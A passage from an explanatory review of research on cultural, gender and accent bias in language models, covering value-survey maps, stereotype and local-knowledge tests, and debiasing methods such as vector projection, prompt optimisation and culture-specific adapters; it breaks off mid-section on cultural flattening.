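The best-known test of values is now historical because it covers only OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. Tao and colleagues asked five of these models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Topics included happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Interviewers had asked representative samples in 107 countries and territories the same questions between 2005 and 2022.

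Tao and colleagues reduced the ten answers to two coordinates by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the answers on which people differ most, then a second weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The result is a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and of homosexuality. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, and the cultural distance between a model *m* and a country *c* is the length of the straight line between them:

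$$d(m,c)=\sqrt{(x_m-x_c)^2+(y_m-y_c)^2}$$

Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as "an average human being", or used one of nine similar descriptions, and averaged the results. GPT-4o was very close to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and far from Jordan, at 4.10. All five models leaned towards self-expression. The average respondent is at about (0.38, −0.01) on this map, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have been near that point.

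The two coordinates capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers. Different sets of answers can also produce the same coordinates, so GPT-4o could have the same coordinates as Finland without answering each question as Finns do.

Naming the country in the prompt reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the country's people from 2.42 to 1.57, but the effect varied widely. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan and rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. GPT-4o's default answers already resembled those of Finns, and naming Finland may have led it to exaggerate what it associates with the country.

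A smaller distance does not always mean a model is better at telling countries apart. Suppose two countries sit at −1 and +1 on some scale. A model that answers 0 for both is 1 away from each. Another model answers −2.1 and +2.1, which is 1.1 away from each, so it scores worse even though only it distinguishes the countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found something close to the first case in real models, whose profiles for different countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. The study therefore rates models by a ratio that also accounts for how far their answers move from the global average.

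### Newer models on the same map

Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure with five open models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Tao and colleagues) | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 |
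| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 |

Four of the five are further from the average country than GPT-4o was, and all five are close together on the self-expression side. Naming the country brought every model closer to it, and instructions optimised by a program brought four of them closer still. These results do not show where the leading models of late 2026 stand, but they give no reason to expect the skew to disappear as models improve.

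All five models come from American companies, so the cluster could reflect those companies' decisions as much as the text on the web. Chinese models seem to differ. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational ones such as harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct cultural perspectives between ChatGPT and China's ErnieBot.

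### Local names and local stereotypes

A model whose opinions resemble those of people in Finland can still know what people drink in Korea. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of knowledge in nine Asian languages. Native speakers labelled 19,530 names of people, authors, dishes, drinks, places and sports clubs as local or Western. The test also includes 2,173 passages from social media, each with a name blanked out. Some passages, such as a Korean post about a drink the writer has to try in Korea, suit only a local name.

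In passages of this kind, four open models rated Western names as more likely than local ones in 30–40% of cases. A model that could not tell the two apart would do so about half the time, so the models had some relevant knowledge, but not much. The figure does not measure how often a user would see a Western name in an answer. A model might correctly rank a famous Korean drink first but still rate wine above an obscure Korean one, and the test would count that against it.

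The models also failed at tasks other than choosing names. When they had to pick out names from longer passages, their accuracy in several languages differed greatly between local and Western names in the same text. Model families also differed in whether they linked a culture with positive or negative sentiment.

Stereotypes need a different test, because a model can know a country's foods and still make crude assumptions about its people. For *JUBAKU*, Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had Japanese writers compose 152 short dialogues, each with a biased and an unbiased reply. In one, a user called Toshiki Sato wants to greet a white exchange student. The biased reply is in English, on the assumption that a white student speaks it, and the unbiased reply is in Japanese.

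| Who chose | Unbiased reply chosen |
|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 23% |
| Worst and best model | 13% and 33% |
| Guessing | 50% |
| Japanese people who had not written the dialogues | 91% |

The nine were models for Japanese, though three are versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They typically scored from just over 50% to more than 80% on three Japanese tests adapted from English ones.

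The scores are low partly by design, because the writers kept a dialogue only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply. They could revise each dialogue up to three times to get that result. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how often models stereotype people in ordinary conversation. But GPT-4o was not one of the nine models tested, and this selection would not have lowered their scores if their mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o's, so they evidently share many of its stereotypes.

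JUBAKU has Japanese content, but its writers also selected for difficulty, so comparing it with the adapted tests doesn't show how much the content alone matters. To find that out, researchers would have to select items from the adapted tests in the same way. Dialogues about region and ethnicity often needed little rewriting before GPT-4o failed, while those about religion and race needed more, which suggests that developers have overlooked regional and ethnic stereotypes more than religious and racial ones.

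### The country a model picks when nobody names one

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked questions with no single right answer, such as which values shape family life, and told the model to choose a place for its answer. They wrote 1,320 questions and translated them into 24 languages, for a total of 31,680. A second model then identified the countries in each answer, and was 98% accurate on a sample the researchers checked.

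| Model | Answers about a country of the prompt's language | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
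| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |

By these counts, Japan leads in five of the eight models, the United States leads in two, and Gemini has a tie. The paper's text gives both five and six as the number of models that favour Japan, and six is consistent with the counts if the tie goes to Japan. Developers' nationality seems to matter little, since the two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mention Japan over three times as often as China.

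Most answers concern a country where the prompt's language is official. By contrast, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, by Wang, Jiao and colleagues, found that earlier GPT models often gave answers from English-speaking culture to questions in other languages. The tests differ, though, and an instruction to choose a place may itself lead a model to favour the language's home country.

The counts for Japan and the United States each exclude prompts in the country's own official language. English prompts therefore add nothing to the United States' count, but they supply 2,893 of Japan's 13,261 mentions. Across the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan's lead is smaller, at 10,368 mentions to 8,782, and each country leads in eleven languages. Japan leads in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, for example, and the United States in Korean, Hindi and Swahili.

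Japan stands out most in answers to English questions. The models mentioned Japan about 27 times per hundred English questions, while 31% of answers concerned all the countries with English as an official language combined. Prompts in languages with little text on the web produced fewer foreign examples overall. In Assamese, 83% of answers concerned India. Across the 24 languages, the number of countries that models mentioned rose with the language's share of a large web collection (rank correlation 0.84).

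To find out when the preference arises, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches them to follow requests. They measured how evenly the mentions were spread over countries by normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

Here *pₖ* is country *k*'s share of the mentions and *K* is the number of countries. *H* is 1 if every country gets the same share and 0 if one country gets everything. *H* fell in eleven of twelve comparisons, for example from 0.79 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. Most tuned models named more countries than before, but they mentioned the United States and Japan much more often.

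Some of the fall in *H* may come from how it is calculated. If *K* is the number of countries that each model named, a few extra countries with one mention each lower *H* even when the other mentions hardly change. But the raw counts support the main finding, because mentions of Japan and the United States rose sharply while those of most other countries fell.

In the OLMo models, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, and later training did little to reverse it. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the share of women in the models' stories, so it seems to affect much more than how well a model follows instructions. Fine-tuning examples may reward vivid, easily recognisable illustrations, and Japan offers many of these, but this is a guess because the study did not examine the fine-tuning data. The comparison also used only English prompts, where the preference for Japan is unusually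 strong.

A preference for Japanese examples is fairly harmless when the user has asked for an example from anywhere. Applying Japanese or American customs to a user who did not name a country would matter more, but the prompts do not test that.

### Accents in interviews and tests

Cultural skew can also affect decisions about people. In a University of Washington study, models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores in interviews and tests than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script (reported in Schlosser 2026, *Accent bias*). The design resembles a hiring test that changes only the name on a résumé.

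A lower score could come from prejudice about the accent or from mishearing the words. Researchers could test this by giving the model an accurate transcript instead of the recording. If the gap disappeared, the sound of the voice was responsible, and checking the model's own transcription would show whether it had misheard. An employer could use the accurate transcript as a remedy in either case, but it would not help everyone, because models also link written dialects of English with stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

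Other studies of speech models found that the effect varies greatly with the task and the model. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much the distribution of a model's open-ended answers shifts with the speaker's accent. With recordings of 24 speakers, the shift was about four times as large when models gave advice as when they reviewed candidates. The models' ranking by accent bias was similar in a second collection of recordings, so the differences between models are probably not due to a few unusual voices.

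*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) gives some reason for caution about the size of the problem. In LFM2-Audio, helpfulness ratings differed by 0.59 points between southern British and eastern European accents, but the spread in Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. When a model acting as judge had to pick the best and worst replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The replies were also about equally respectful, with ties in 88% of comparisons, so a user has little chance of noticing when the advice is slightly less useful.

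### The order and wording of survey questions

A survey can show which culture a model resembles only if the model's answers stay much the same when the presentation changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, and separately asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries' answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

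Tao and colleagues averaged results over ten descriptions of the respondent and saw no systematic effect of the wording. But the descriptions differ only in phrases such as "typical person" and "average individual", and the questions and answer formats stayed the same. Agreement among the ten versions is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's answers would still place it near Finland if the answer options were reversed.

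Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a task that does not mention values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models which applicant they preferred. The preferences changed when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and when the prompt called them career coaches instead of hiring managers, so a model could appear to favour long-term thinking in one version of the test and not in another.

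A model can appear to prefer some countries over others only because it has no neutral answer to choose. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between two outcomes and reported that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Khan and colleagues gave it a scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose that option in every comparison among 11 countries. When they removed the middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

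The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no such bias. Post-training may have led it to answer that all lives are equal whenever it can, and it might still treat countries unequally when drafting a plan to distribute aid. The experiment shows that a ranking from forced choices is poor evidence of how the model would answer if it could decline to choose.

Results on a few topics are also a poor predictor of results on others. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from only one or two of the dimensions. The match was barely better than chance. Human survey data gave no better a match, so the problem comes from short questionnaires as much as from the models.

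Khan and colleagues found that when models were simply told to answer like someone from a particular country, their answers were 6.14 times as far from those of people there as countries' answers were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people from any other country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model is.

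That comparison is probably too hard on the models. A country's answer to a question is an average over many people, while a model picks a single option. An ordinary citizen would also be a long way from the national average. If people within a country differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale, a typical citizen's distance from the average, relative to the distance between two countries, is roughly

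$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2}\times 0.114}\approx 1.9$$

By this estimate, a model given the optimised prompt is about as far from the average as an individual citizen is, while a model given the plain instruction is much further away. Tao and colleagues found that a plain instruction usually helped, but they measured success after reducing ten answers to two coordinates, where errors on different questions can cancel out.

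Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their tests in advance, as the Bocconi team did for its hiring experiments.

### Disagreement within a country

A national average can also misrepresent the people it summarises. Suppose people in two countries rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10. In the first country, half answer 5 and half answer 6, while in the second, half answer 1 and half answer 10. Both averages are 5.5, so a model that answers 5 and 6 equally often matches both, even though nobody in the second country gives either answer. *Multilingual != Multicultural* avoids this problem by comparing the whole distribution of a model's answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the distribution in the World Values Survey.

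Cultural consensus theory can also be used to test whether a group has shared answers at all. Anthropologists developed it in the 1980s for questions whose answers the researcher does not know. If people share a culture, their answers will be correlated, and those who agree most with everyone else probably know the shared answers best. The theory estimates both the shared answers and how well each person knows them from the same data.

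Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, carry this out in three steps. They first calculate the correlation between the answers of every pair of respondents and put these correlations in a matrix. The matrix's first eigenvector, *v*, then gives each respondent a number that is large for people who agree with many others. Dividing its size by the 99th percentile of all respondents' values gives the competence score *cₙ*. Finally, the consensus answer to question *m* is an average of the answers *Rₙₘ* in which competent respondents count for more:

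$$c_n=\frac{|v_n|}{Q_{99}(|v|)}\qquad\qquad \tilde y_m=\frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n}$$

The strength of the consensus is the share of the variance that this first pattern explains, which is the largest eigenvalue *λ*₁ divided by the sum of all of them. A simple case makes the number easier to read. If every pair among *N* respondents has the same correlation *r*, then

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}\approx r$$

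for large *N*. The strength of a consensus is thus roughly the average correlation between two people's answers.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to 12 topics from the World Values Survey in ten countries. Five are ethnically diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five are less so (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). Ten models answered the questions for each country under six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers to compare with those of real respondents.

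| Topic | Consensus answers that match: diverse, less diverse | Models' consensus minus people's: diverse, less diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100%, 80% | +0.17, +0.18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 80%, 88% | +0.23, +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +0.20, +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −0.03, −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the answers that people share, but agreed with each other more than people do. On science and technology, they agreed with each other on answers that mostly differed from the population's. On happiness in the less diverse countries, the models agreed on little, although the people there did agree. A single score for cultural alignment would combine these failures, which need different corrections.

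Some of the models' extra agreement comes from the study's design. The 60 sets of answers are not independent, because they come from ten models given six prompts each, and five of those models belong to the Qwen family. If each model gave identical answers under all six prompts, and different models' answers had a correlation of 0.3, the repetition alone would raise the measured consensus by about 0.06. That could account for several of the smaller gaps in the other topics, but not for the gap of 0.23.

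The prompts also steered the models towards a country without giving each one a particular citizen to imitate. Sixty descriptions of a typical Mexican should agree with each other more than sixty Mexicans would. This extra agreement is a serious fault if a company uses model answers in place of a survey, but a smaller one if a traveller wants to know what most people in Mexico think.

On some topics the models got higher competence scores than people, but this only means that the models' answers were closer to the majority's. An atheist in a devout country would get a low score for religious values, however well they knew the country's religion.

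## Do debiasing, prompting and fine-tuning correct the skews?

Debiasing, prompting and fine-tuning can each reduce a measured skew, sometimes by a lot, but they usually don't eliminate it. A method that works on one test may leave the association intact elsewhere, shift the error onto another group, or make the model give everybody the same answer.

### Removing a gender direction

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a geometric way to take gender out of word vectors, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They chose pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and calculated the direction along which the pairs differ most. Call this direction *g*, scaled to length 1. From the vector *w* of a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part that lies along *g*:

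$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Words such as "grandmother" kept their gender, so people had to decide which word pairs define gender and which words should be neutral. Anyone can read and dispute those lists.

Suppose vectors have only two coordinates and *g* is (1, 0). The first coordinate then measures gender, with positive values for female. The second reflects the company a word keeps in text, for example with caring and grooming terms at one end and tools at the other.

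| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| hairdresser | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| mechanic | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| carpenter | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

If "she" lies at (1, 0), debiasing lowers its cosine with "nurse" from 0.6 to 0, and a test that compares occupations with "she" and "he" finds no bias. But "nurse" still points the same way as "hairdresser" and the opposite way from "mechanic". Anyone who knows that "hairdresser" was closer to "she" than to "he" before debiasing can infer that "nurse" was too.

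Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg tested debiased word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). Words that had been associated with women still clustered together, and a program could recover a word's old association from what remained of its vector. The projection used to debias the vectors had mostly hidden the bias from the usual test. Removing everything that correlates with gender would not solve the problem, because it would also remove the information that nurses and hairdressers work with people and mechanics work with machines.

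### Reweighting and balancing the examples

Developers can also intervene in training, by making each example from a small group count for more. If *R*₁ and *R*₀ are the average losses within the majority and the minority, equal weights give

$$L=\tfrac12 R_1+\tfrac12 R_0$$

When a minority group makes up 3% of the data, a change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.1 and raises the minority's by 2 still reduces the average loss, so ordinary training moves toward it. Weighting the two groups equally means the same change raises the average by 0.95, so training moves away from it.

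Reweighting makes each minority example count about 32 times as much as a majority one, so any mislabelled or odd example among them has a much larger effect too. A large network may also memorise the few minority examples it has. Reweighting doesn't help when a question gives no sign of the culture it concerns.

There is better evidence for balancing the text itself. Swapping pronouns near job titles and retraining reduced a model's gender bias. But it is hard to know what to balance. The fine-tuning text for OLMo 3 had nearly equal numbers of female and male words, yet the odds of a female character still more than doubled.

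### Even answers, uneven representations

A chat model might learn to treat women and men alike in its answers but keep the association in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for this in three older open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

They needed a measure of how expert a model takes its user to be. They wrote one set of sentences typical of experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another typical of beginners, and averaged the activations *h* for each set at a middle layer of the model. The difference between the averages is a direction, *e*, and a new prompt's expertise score *E* is the component of its activation along that direction:

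$$e=\bar h_{\text{expert}}-\bar h_{\text{novice}}\qquad\qquad E=\frac{h\cdot e}{\|e\|}$$

This is much the same geometry as Bolukbasi's, but it is used to measure an association instead of removing it. To check that the direction affects behaviour, Fuentes and Mueller added multiples of *e* to the activations while the models answered work questions. This made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and rarer words, while subtracting *e* made them simpler.

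They then asked the models 2,000 questions from 20 occupations, adding a sentence about the user's gender, race or income. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with gender or race, but the expertise score varied more. Gemma-2-2B, for example, scored White and Black users above Hispanic and Asian ones. Income affected both the score and the answers.

The evidence on gender is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The caption to its main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race, although Fuentes and Mueller find some within particular occupations. Adding the user's profession to the prompt usually narrowed the differences between groups in two of the models but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

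In a second task the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that suggested different genders and races. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, even where the internal scores did. The test could easily have missed a modest bias, since a gap of 4.8 percentage points, like the one in the Bocconi résumé study, amounts to about five résumés out of 111. Adding the expertise direction raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. In Llama-3-8B, though, rejected candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones, so a high score does not reliably mean a better chance of being hired.

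An internal difference harms nobody unless it affects the model's answers. Fuentes and Mueller raise the possibility that later fine-tuning or an unusual prompt could make it do so, but they did not test this or propose a way to remove the difference. Their method is most useful to developers as a warning sign, because an outside auditor who can only send prompts cannot see the activations.

### Searching for a better prompt

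In the résumé study, telling the models to ignore gender changed almost nothing. Instead of guessing at better wording by hand, researchers can have software search for it. Eren and colleagues tried this on cultural values using DSPy, which treats an instruction as an adjustable part of a program.

The hand-written starting point was "You are a citizen of", followed by the country. A second language model proposed new instructions. The software ran the target model on the ten survey questions with each one, measured how far its answers fell from those of real people on the map of values, and used the results to guide the next proposals. If *θ* is the instruction, *C* the set of countries used for tuning and *d* the distance for model *m* and country *c*, the search looks for

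$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}d(m,c;\theta)$$

Like ordinary training, this procedure minimises an average, but it searches over sentences instead of parameters. Eren and colleagues tuned the instruction on 80% of the countries and tested it on the remaining 20%, repeating this five times so that every country appeared in a test set.

| Model | Distance, hand-written prompt | Distance, optimised prompt | Change |
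|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 2.01 | 0.82 | −59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.01 | 1.50 | −25% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.78 | 1.36 | −23% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.69 | 1.37 | −19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 1.35 | +39% |

The table shows the more successful of two search procedures, with a large model proposing the instructions. Testing both procedures with a large and a small proposer on five target models gave twenty combinations. The optimised prompt beat the hand-written sentence in only eight of them, and in one of those by less than 0.01. A developer would therefore have to test an optimised prompt against a simple one before trusting it.

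The gains also depend on the country. Compared with the default, the optimised prompt brought GPT-OSS 120B's answers 4.29 closer to Jordan's but only 0.14 closer to those of the United States, where the default answers were already closer. These figures may slightly overstate the gains, because they come from a pool that includes countries used for tuning.

A bigger concern is that the program optimises the model's position on the map, and an instruction can put a model in the right place even when its answers to individual questions are wrong. Eren and colleagues caution that a shorter distance need not mean suitable behaviour in an open conversation. An easy first check would be to test the model on survey questions left out of the tuning.

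A cultural prompt can also make a model worse at a task. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* tested Llama 3.1 8B on moderating online text, using a long prompt drawn from anthropological methods. The paper measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that deserved flagging with the share of offending texts that the model caught. The prompt raised the score for detecting offensive language in Arabic from 39 to 76 out of 100, but lowered the score for detecting gender bias in Chinese from 17 to zero, meaning the model correctly flagged no cases.

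### Fine-tuning for one group

Prompts draw on what a model has already learned, while fine-tuning can add to it. In an early example, Ohashi, Nakagawa and Iyatomi (2024) trained a small Japanese model on 31,184 sentences with moral labels (*Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement*). The model scored 0.756 on sentences that require knowledge of Japan, close to the 0.787 of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. It correctly judged that bringing a potted plant to a hospital patient is unacceptable in Japan, which GPT-4 Turbo got wrong.

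Much cultural fine-tuning now uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a matrix of original parameters *W* fixed and learns a small addition made of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers call the addition an adapter and can store it separately from the model.

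Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used adapters to help the people a model represented worst. They described 63 types of person from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education. For each type they asked a model 100 times how important God is in that person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the spread of answers with that of real respondents by the normalised Wasserstein distance. With *F*(*k*) as the share of answers at *k* or below, it is

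$$\hat W_1=\frac19\sum_{k=1}^{9}\big|F_{\text{people}}(k)-F_{\text{model}}(k)\big|$$

The distance is 0 if the model's answers have the same distribution as the people's, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10. If half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, a model that always answers 5 has a distance of 0.5.

Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, did worst on five groups of Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to 236 other questions, none about religion. Training took under 14 minutes.

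| Types of person | Number | Average change in distance | Closer | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, targeted | 5 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| American, other | 12 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovak | 23 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

Czolgowski and Iyasele thought the improvement on an unseen question showed that the adapter had learned how these Americans answer surveys in general. A simpler explanation is that the adapter pushed all answers towards the religious end of the scale. That would help with Americans and Slovaks, whose averages are 6.7 and 6.4, and hurt with Chinese respondents, whose average is 2.8. The average change over all 58 untargeted types was small and not statistically significant, so a developer looking only at that number would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

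The 50% figure makes the damage look somewhat worse than it was, because Bielik started much closer to Chinese respondents. Their average distance rose from 0.17 to about 0.25, still below the 0.28 of the targeted Americans after training. But the distance for the worst-served type rose from 0.365 (an American man) before training to 0.439 (an elderly Chinese man with little education) afterwards.

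The same fine-tuning failed on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model that was least accurate for Chinese people. It tended to give them a 7 or 8 for the importance of God, while 52% of real Chinese respondents answered 1. Fine-tuning it on five types of Chinese respondent moved its answers further from the real ones for four of them. Qwen is smaller than Bielik and its answers started further from the real ones, but two models and one survey question are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

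### Applying a culture only where it belongs

Bielik's adapter was active for every prompt, regardless of whom the prompt described. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* avoids this by training a separate adapter for each culture. Its system, CultureManager, searches the web for material about a culture, has GPT-4o turn it into about 1,000 training examples in the format of the task, and trains an adapter on them. When a new text arrives, the base model decides which culture it belongs to and loads the matching adapter, or none if no culture fits.

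| Moderation tasks in | Original model | Fine-tuned on that country's survey answers | Fine-tuned on all five countries' survey answers | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 43 | 38 | 57 |
| Bengali | 48 | 49 | 48 | 52 |
| Chinese | 30 | 23 | 24 | 50 |
| Spanish | 48 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Turkish | 44 | 53 | 44 | 62 |

The scores are F1 averages for Llama 3.1 8B over two tasks per language. Survey answers transferred poorly to moderation and made it worse in Chinese, perhaps because knowing how much people value family is little help in judging what counts as spam. Mixing five countries' survey answers lowered the score in four languages, but mixing an enlarged version of the survey data helped in three of the five.

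Llama 3.3 70B improved much less in Arabic, from 65 to 68, but its Bengali score rose from 33 to 51. Cultural training evidently still helps a larger model in some languages.

The system chose the right adapter more than 95% of the time on most tasks, but these choices were fairly easy because a text in Turkish usually belongs to Turkish culture. An English question about a dinner in Ankara might lack that kind of language clue. No person checked the training examples, so each adapter contains GPT-4o's summary of a culture, including any errors and outsider's views.

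Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, train a model to tell for itself when culture should matter. Their examples come in pairs. One sentence calls for something local, such as a typical Korean dessert drink, and the other, about drinking something alone at home, does not. Both have the same two candidate endings, the Korean drink sikhye and espresso. Let *s* be the log-probability of an ending in its sentence minus its log-probability without any sentence, so that a common word gets no advantage from being common. The gap between the two endings in a context *c* is

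$$\Delta(c)=s(\text{local}\mid c)-s(\text{other}\mid c)$$

Training then minimises a different loss for each kind of sentence:

$$L_{\text{cue}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(c)}{\tau}\right)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{no cue}}=\left(\frac{\Delta(c)}{\kappa}\right)^2$$

The first loss falls as the local drink's score rises relative to the other's, and the second is lowest when the two scores are equal. *σ* is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and *τ* and *κ* set the scale. A third term keeps the gap between the scores in neutral sentences close to its original value.

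Across four models and ten languages, in sentences that called for a local name, a Western name beat a local one in an average of 24% of comparisons, down from 43%. In neutral sentences, the final average was 50.2%, almost an even split. Lee and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on five general benchmarks, and no score fell by more than 0.4 points.

Lee and colleagues compared CoCoA with two older methods designed to remove social stereotypes by treating groups alike in every context. In Korean, one of the older methods cut Llama's preference for Western names from 47% to 21% where a Korean name belonged, but also from 49% to 22% in neutral sentences, so the model favoured Korean names in both contexts. CoCoA cut the first figure to 4% and left the second at 51%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which Lee and colleagues had trained only on neutral sentences. It still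 supports their main point that equal treatment in every context is the wrong target for cultural knowledge.

CoCoA has so far worked only on fill-in-the-blank tasks with clear cues and a choice between local and Western names. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate version for each language, so the experiment cannot show whether one model could learn both Korean and Vietnamese preferences without the kind of spillover seen in Bielik.

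*AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) introduces a test of longer answers, using 1,500 English questions sorted by UNESCO's categories of culture. Other models judged whether the answers contained stereotypes, treated a varied culture as uniform, applied a norm in the wrong place or were too cautious to be informative. CulturePark, a culturally fine-tuned model, made at least one of these errors in 36% of its answers, compared with 55% for Qwen3-8B, which had no such tuning.

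The 18-point gap is between different models, so it does not measure the effect of cultural tuning on either. Kashyap and colleagues also tested two general models without special cultural tuning, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a combined score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Gemini matched CulturePark at 49.1 and Claude reached 50.3. Just over half the questions are about festivals, so the results reflect how models handle celebrations more than culture as a whole.

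### Cultural flattening

Most of these studies test whether a model's answers move closer to those of the people it is supposed to represent. The answers can move closer on average while no longer reflecting the differences between those people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured both in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues took 31 questions from the World Values Survey and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. A prompt described each respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and the model had to answer as that person. For fine-tuning, they used the answers of 20 other people per country.

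Both of their measures start from the similarity *S* between two answers *a* and *b*. If the *K* options have an order, such as degrees of trust, near misses earn partial credit:

$$S(a,b)=1-\frac{|a-b|}{K-1}$$

For options without an order, *S* is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment *A* is the average similarity between the model's answer *M* and the real person's answer *H*. Diversity *D* is the average dissimilarity between the model's own answers for two people *i* and *j* from different countries:

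$$A=\operatorname{mean}\,S(M_i,H_i)\qquad\qquad D=\operatorname{mean}\,\big[1-S(M_i,M_j)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues multiply both scores, alignment and diversity, by 100. Real people have an alignment of 100 with themselves and a diversity of 37.9, so a model should aim for that level of diversity rather than the highest possible.

The two can differ. Suppose, for example, that in every country 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B, and the options have no order.

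| Model | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers A for a random 60% of people | 52 | 48 |
| Always answers A | 60 | 0 |
| Gives each person's real answer | 100 | 48 |

The second model knows no more about anybody than the first, but its alignment is eight points higher. That is well within the range of improvements Zhang and colleagues found, which ran from 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity fell steeply in all six models:

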